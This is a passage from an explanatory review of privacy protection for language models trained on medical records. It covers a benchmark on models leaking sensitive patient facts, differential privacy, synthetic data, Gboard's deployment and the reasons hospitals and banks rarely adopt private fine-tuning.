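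Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured this risk in *MEDPRIV-BENCH* with 2,938 cases based on published patient reports. They used AI to add invented sensitive facts to each record, such as suicidal thoughts or living in a car, and to write a question that a model could answer better by using those facts. They then tested nine models on 738 of the cases and used a classifier to check which facts the answers revealed. The table shows results for three of them.

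| Model | Protection | Usefulness (out of 5) | Sensitive facts revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | None | 4.89 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | Instruction to protect privacy | 4.88 | 42.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 4.14 | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Instruction to protect privacy | 4.32 | 86.5% |
| Med42-v2-8B | None | 3.87 | 72.8% |
| Med42-v2-8B | Instruction to protect privacy | 3.71 | 67.6% |
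| Med42-v2-8B | Fine-tuning on the benchmark's training cases | 4.25 | 38.9% |
| Med42-v2-8B | Random changes to the wording | 3.03 | 20.5% |

The instruction worked better for identifying details than for medical ones. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it cut the share of identifying details revealed from 36.1% to 6.2%, but the model still revealed 61.1% of the facts about mental health. A length limit was much more effective and reduced usefulness only slightly. Limiting GPT-5-nano to 100 words in addition to the privacy instruction cut the share of answers that revealed at least one sensitive fact from 54.6% to 14.8%, while usefulness fell from 4.88 to 4.53.

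Guan and colleagues call the method in the last row local differential privacy. It randomly swaps some of the model's chosen words for other likely ones. Its privacy budget applies to each token, so the total budget for a patient grows with the length of the answer. The fine-tuning in the row above didn't use differential privacy, so the benchmark can't show how private fine-tuning would compare.

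These percentages probably overstate the danger in an ordinary clinic. Human reviewers flagged 47.3% of a sample of answers as leaking, while the classifier flagged 63.7% of the same sample. The study also counts a fact as leaked whenever it appears in an answer, no matter who is asking, but a doctor treating a suicidal patient needs to know about the suicidal thoughts. The results are more relevant to a tool whose answers go to people who shouldn't see the full record. Even then, the patient at risk is the one whose record the software looked up, whereas a fine-tuned model can reveal information about a patient nobody asked about.

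Hosting a model in-house keeps records away from outside suppliers and makes it harder for an attacker to get a full copy of the model, but it doesn't change what the answers contain. Guan and colleagues ran three of their nine models on their own machines. Without protection, these revealed 73% to 78% of the sensitive facts, within the 57% to 97% range of the models they used through outside services.

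Secure hardware hides the records during training, but the finished model can leak as much about them as one trained on ordinary hardware.

Synthetic data can provide the same guarantee as private fine-tuning if the hospital trains the generator with DP. What can leak then depends on ε and the unit of privacy. Israel's health ministry used DP to publish a synthetic table of births from 2014, with ε = 9.98 for each birth. Its team chose to keep ε below 10 after looking at earlier releases. According to Desfontaines, the team wrote custom code and had to patch vulnerabilities, so producing synthetic data still took expertise.

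Google combines synthetic data with DP for Gboard's proofreading feature, which uses a large language model. Public models generate imitation phone messages without access to any user data. Small models privately fine-tuned on phones then help identify the messages most like real typing, and those messages get more weight in training. Xu and Zhang explain that training large models on phones would strain the current system. A hospital that holds its notes centrally wouldn't have this problem.

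Rosenblatt, Howe and Stoyanovich (2024) interviewed 17 US data experts in fields such as economics, medicine and public policy for *Are Data Experts Buying into Differentially Private Synthetic Data?* Most did not use DP synthetic data and would consider it only as a last resort. They worried that noise could lead to wrong decisions about individuals or small groups. All 17 wanted results checked against the real data, though they disagreed about how, and all saw that synthetic data could open up records researchers can't otherwise use. Only four worked in industry and one was a professor of medicine, so the interviews provide little evidence about AI teams in hospitals or banks.

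Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest a system like driver licensing, in which researchers start with very noisy data and earn access to more accurate data or the original records. A hospital could let outside developers build a model on synthetic notes and have approved staff do the final training on real ones. The final model would need its own privacy protection.

### Is a lack of expertise the reason?

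Expertise and the amount of data could explain DP adoption at Google and Microsoft equally well. Both companies employ DP researchers, and both have far more users than any hospital has patients. Gboard, Google's keyboard app, provides evidence for both explanations. In Spain, a better algorithm cut ε from 5.37 to 3.42 without using more phones per round, so that gain came from expertise alone. In Brazil, getting ε below 1 took the same algorithm and at least 12 million phones.

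Some organisations have deployed differential privacy despite the difficulty of choosing ε. In their review, Khavkin and Toch found that 8 of 32 commercial deployments gave no reason for their privacy settings. This fits Cyffers's view that the problem of setting ε is overstated, although the review would not include projects abandoned because nobody could agree on ε.

Loss of accuracy is a strong rival explanation. Cyffers cites results on ImageNet, where the best models trained without DP reach about 90% accuracy and a model trained entirely with DP reached 39.2% at ε = 8. Fine-tuning with DP usually loses much less accuracy, but *PACZERO* (Ertan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) still describes the trade-off between privacy and usefulness as harsh and proposes a different privacy guarantee.

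The method creates 128 random subsets of the records, with each record in half of them, and secretly picks one subset. At each step, it calculates whether each subset would move the model forwards or backwards along a random direction, and releases only the chosen subset's result. If all the subsets give the same result, releasing it reveals nothing about which one was picked. If the results differ, the method randomises the one it releases or, in one version, releases the majority result.

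The majority version's accuracy stayed within 2 points of the same kind of training without privacy in all 16 settings tested. But it is guaranteed to hide only whether Anna's note was in the chosen subset. The calculation uses every record, and an attacker may still learn that her note was in the full collection, which a hospital would usually want to hide.

Accuracy loss can't be the only obstacle to adoption. Chest X-ray models pretrained on other X-rays lost only about five points at ε ≤ 1, so if accuracy were all that mattered, large imaging departments should have been among the first to deploy private models. Neither Desfontaines nor Khavkin and Toch mention one that has.

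Lack of demand probably explains more. Google requires DP for every new Gboard language model that learns from user data, and Microsoft sets a maximum ε for machine learning. No law imposes anything similar on hospitals or banks. Khavkin and Toch suggest that the difficulty of complying with laws such as HIPAA has slowed adoption in healthcare. But HIPAA allows much internal use of identifiable records, so hospitals may have little need for DP.

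Cheaper alternatives also reduce demand for private fine-tuning. A hospital that wants a model to answer questions about individual patients can give it their records when needed instead of training it on them, which also keeps the answers up to date. Private fine-tuning is most useful for a model that has to learn from many patients, for example to predict diagnoses, and that people outside the hospital will use.

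The main obstacle depends on the organisation. A clinic with 500 records has too little data for even a specialist to get both strong privacy and good accuracy. For a bank tracing a particular suspicious account, encryption is the better tool. Expertise matters most at a large hospital or bank that has plenty of data, a suitable base model and a plan to share the result. A specialist could well determine whether such an organisation's project succeeds, but it has little reason to hire one unless a customer or regulator asks for privacy. To test whether a lack of expertise is holding these organisations back, researchers could offer a group of them a free specialist and count how many then deploy a private model.
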